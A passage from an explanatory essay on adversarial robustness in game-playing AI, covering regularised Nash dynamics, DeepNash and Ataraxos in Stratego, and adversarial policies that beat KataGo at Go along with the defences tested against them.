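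The league's exploiters also attacked the main agents, and they succeeded less often as training went on, which suggests that the main agents became more robust. But a better attacker might still have beaten the main agents, and nobody can compute the best possible reply in a game with about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step.

### A moving penalty for Stratego

Learners can cycle even in a game with two actions. In matching pennies, player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If player 1 favours heads, player 2 learns to play tails. Player 1 then switches to tails, player 2 switches to heads, and so on. Their average play approaches half heads and half tails, consistent with the theory of no-regret learning, but their current strategies never settle.

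In a matrix game the players can simply use the average. In a large game, each strategy is a neural network, and averaging hundreds of them takes either a lot of memory or another error-prone round of learning. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore used a method whose current strategy converges. Regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD) repeats three steps:

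1. Choose a reference strategy for each player, and change the rewards to penalise departures from it.
2. Let both players learn in the changed game until they settle.
3. Make the strategies they settled on the new references, and start again.

If a player chooses action *a* with probability π(*a*) and its reference does so with probability π_ref(*a*), the penalty is

η log(π(*a*) / π_ref(*a*))

where η sets its strength. The other player receives whatever this player pays, so the game stays zero-sum. The penalty damps the circling, and the distance to the resting point shrinks exponentially. The resting point is not yet an equilibrium of the original game, because the penalty pulls it towards the references, but moving the references gradually removes this bias.

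Perolat and colleagues start both players at 99.9% heads with η = 0.2. They report the first resting point, and the same equations give the others.

| Resting point | Player 1 plays heads | Player 2 plays heads |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 90% | 26% |
| 2 | 47% | 39% |
| 3 | 48% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |

At the first resting point, player 1 would earn about 0.95 more per round from tails than from heads. It still plays mostly heads because the penalty for departing from its reference, which almost never plays tails, cancels the gain. With the next reference, the penalty for playing tails is much smaller.

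Stratego is a board game for two players who each arrange 40 pieces in secret. Each player can see where the opponent's pieces are but learns what a piece is only when it fights. The game has about 10⁵³⁵ possible states. Perolat and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind built DeepNash, a program that applies the three steps with a neural network. It won at least 97% of its games against each of eight earlier programs. On Gravon, the largest online platform for Stratego, it won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong human players and reached third place.

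The proof of convergence assumes that the players reach each resting point exactly. DeepNash instead trains for a fixed number of steps before moving on, and its network can only approximate the strategies in the proof. It also removes unlikely moves and filters out obvious mistakes during play, which the proof doesn't cover.

The DeepNash paper reports that DeepNash converges to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. But any pair of strategies meets that definition if ε is large enough, and the paper describes computing a best reply in Stratego as intractable, so the size of ε is unknown. R-NaD came close to unexploitable play in repeated rock-paper-scissors, but that game is small enough for exploitability to be computed.

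DeepMind (2022) described DeepNash as very hard to exploit and cited its top-three ranking as evidence, but a ranking only measures results against the people who happened to play. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion, may have provided better evidence. He spent months finding weaknesses in successive versions so that the team could fix them, though the published results do not include how often he could still beat the final version.

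### The stronger Stratego program

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger system, Ataraxos, which cost a few thousand dollars to train. Ataraxos also uses regularisation, the general name for penalties like R-NaD's. Its main advance is to match the strength of the regularisation to the size of each learning step. Both start large, for fast progress, and shrink together, which keeps learning stable without leaving the final strategy too biased.

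Ataraxos also searches during play, which DeepNash doesn't do. A second network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces from the moves so far. The program plays out each candidate move under many of these predictions, then makes one more small learning update for the current decision.

Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, losing 1 and drawing 4. The match was a mild form of attack because Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, had three weeks to prepare between games, and earned an extra $100 for each win. At the 2025 world championship, it won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

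This is better evidence of robustness than AlphaStar's anonymous games, because one expert had repeated chances to find a weakness. But 20 games is far fewer than a trained attacker can play, and people can miss a weakness for a long time, as they did with Go programs.

### Beating KataGo without playing well

KataGo is the strongest open-source program for Go, in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. It learns by playing against itself and chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, and at 4,096 visits per move KataGo is far stronger than any human.

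In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers, which they call adversaries, against a frozen copy of KataGo. An adversary can only make legal moves, but during its own search it can use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It trains first against weak early versions of KataGo that do no search, then against later versions and more search as it improves.

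The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. After the researchers gave KataGo a simple rule against such passes, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

Repeating the attack against the patched program produced an adversary with a different trick. It induces KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture. The adversary won every game when KataGo played without search, and 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. Even at 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary won 72%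 of 50 games.

Yet the adversary is a poor Go player. Human amateurs beat it, it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, which is another rock-paper-scissors cycle. Researchers had expected such cycles to become rare among highly skilled Go players. Many people had played against KataGo and studied its moves since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited this weakness before.

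The trained adversary carried over poorly to other superhuman programs, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Its strategy carried over much better when people used it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other people have since used the strategy to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and several other programs. Testing only whether the learned policy transferred would have badly understated how vulnerable those programs were.

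### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to remove the weakness.

KataGo's developer had already tried one of these defenses, starting a small share of self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. This stopped the original adversary, but Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries that beat the improved program. One of them uses no ring. It gets KataGo to give away two stones, then uses the rule against repeating a position to prevent the recapture.

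They also ran nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat the adversary. Finally, they trained a new program with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently from KataGo's network, in case the weakness came from the network design.

| Defence | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
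| Practice positions, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Fresh ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Fresh ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

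(In the last row, the visits are those of the new program.)

All three defences failed against new adversaries, but to different degrees. After nine rounds of one defence, an adversary that started from an early checkpoint won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits and almost none when it used 4,096. The defence had made this attack much harder, at least when KataGo searched more. The ninth adversary, which built on the previous eight, still won 42% of games at a much higher level of search. It needed only about a quarter as much computation as the program it beat.

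The defended programs learned to beat particular attacks without learning a general defence. A person who understands one ring attack can easily defend against the others, whatever the size of the ring or the pattern of stones inside it, but KataGo lost again when these details changed. Each round of defence took little computation, but finding new attacks for KataGo to train on took 18 times as much.

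### Failed methods or unmet conditions

One explanation for these results is that equilibrium methods stop working in large games. If so, programs trained with them should be about as easy to attack as programs trained with plain self-play, and adding opponents or rounds should help little. The alternative is that the theorems still hold but no program has come close to meeting their conditions. In that case, programs should become harder to exploit as their training gets closer to those conditions, and attacks should succeed where the learner's approximations are worst.

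Poker suggests that size alone does not defeat these methods. Perolat and colleagues note that versions of counterfactual regret minimisation that store every decision point in a table have handled games with up to 10¹⁴ decision points. Researchers essentially solved limit hold'em this way, and it is far larger than any small matrix game. Stratego has too many decision points for a table, so a network has to estimate what to do in positions it has never seen, and the convergence proofs do not cover its mistakes.

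AlphaStar's ablations also fit the second explanation. The exploiters brought training closer to a true search for best replies, and the league became much less exploitable by the researchers' measure. But training was still far from what fictitious self-play requires. Without human games to learn from, AlphaStar's rating was only 149, below the 418 of the game's built-in "very easy" opponent, and a learner that weak cannot be finding anything close to a best reply.

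Wang and colleagues point out that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium. KataGo's training lacks this guarantee because it does not learn exact best replies to a mixture of all its past strategies. The successful attack on KataGo is therefore not direct evidence against the equilibrium methods R-NaD or PSRO, both of which Tseng and colleagues suggest as possible remedies.

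Their nine rounds of attack and defence are a closer test, because the procedure resembles PSRO, which also keeps adding replies until nothing new wins. The rounds made KataGo harder to beat, but new attacks kept succeeding. This result fits both explanations. The Double Oracle algorithm behind PSRO is only certain to stop once it has included every strategy that matters, and in Go nine rounds could cover almost none of them. On the other hand, a method that needs an impossible number of rounds fails in practice, even if a theorem guarantees that it eventually stops.

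KataGo loses to the ring attack because it misjudges a type of position, a problem that cannot arise in matrix games such as matching pennies, which have only one position. Go has no hidden information, so an unexploitable player needs no randomness, and the obstacle is not circling around a mixed strategy, as it is in matching pennies. R-NaD's success in matching pennies shows that it can stop the circling, but gives no reason to expect a network to judge unfamiliar positions correctly.

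High win rates do little to show which explanation is right, because programs can reach them without equilibrium methods. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used plain self-play to train an agent for a strategy game with hidden information and long horizons, and it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. In a conference abstract on the same system, Straka and Schmid write that they dropped population-based self-play, the kind of training AlphaStar's league used, and found that simpler methods were enough. Rudolph and colleagues made exact measurements in smaller games and likewise found no advantage for specialised algorithms over generic ones.

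Unmet conditions explain more of the evidence, especially the poker results and the benefit of AlphaStar's exploiters. But this explanation can be used to excuse almost any failure, since no program for a game as large as Go or Stratego will meet the conditions exactly. A fairer test would train adversaries against two Stratego programs of equal strength, one built with an equilibrium method and one with plain self-play, and give both attacks the same computing budget. The ring attack used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. For a program as cheap to train as Ataraxos, 14% would be a few hundred dollars.
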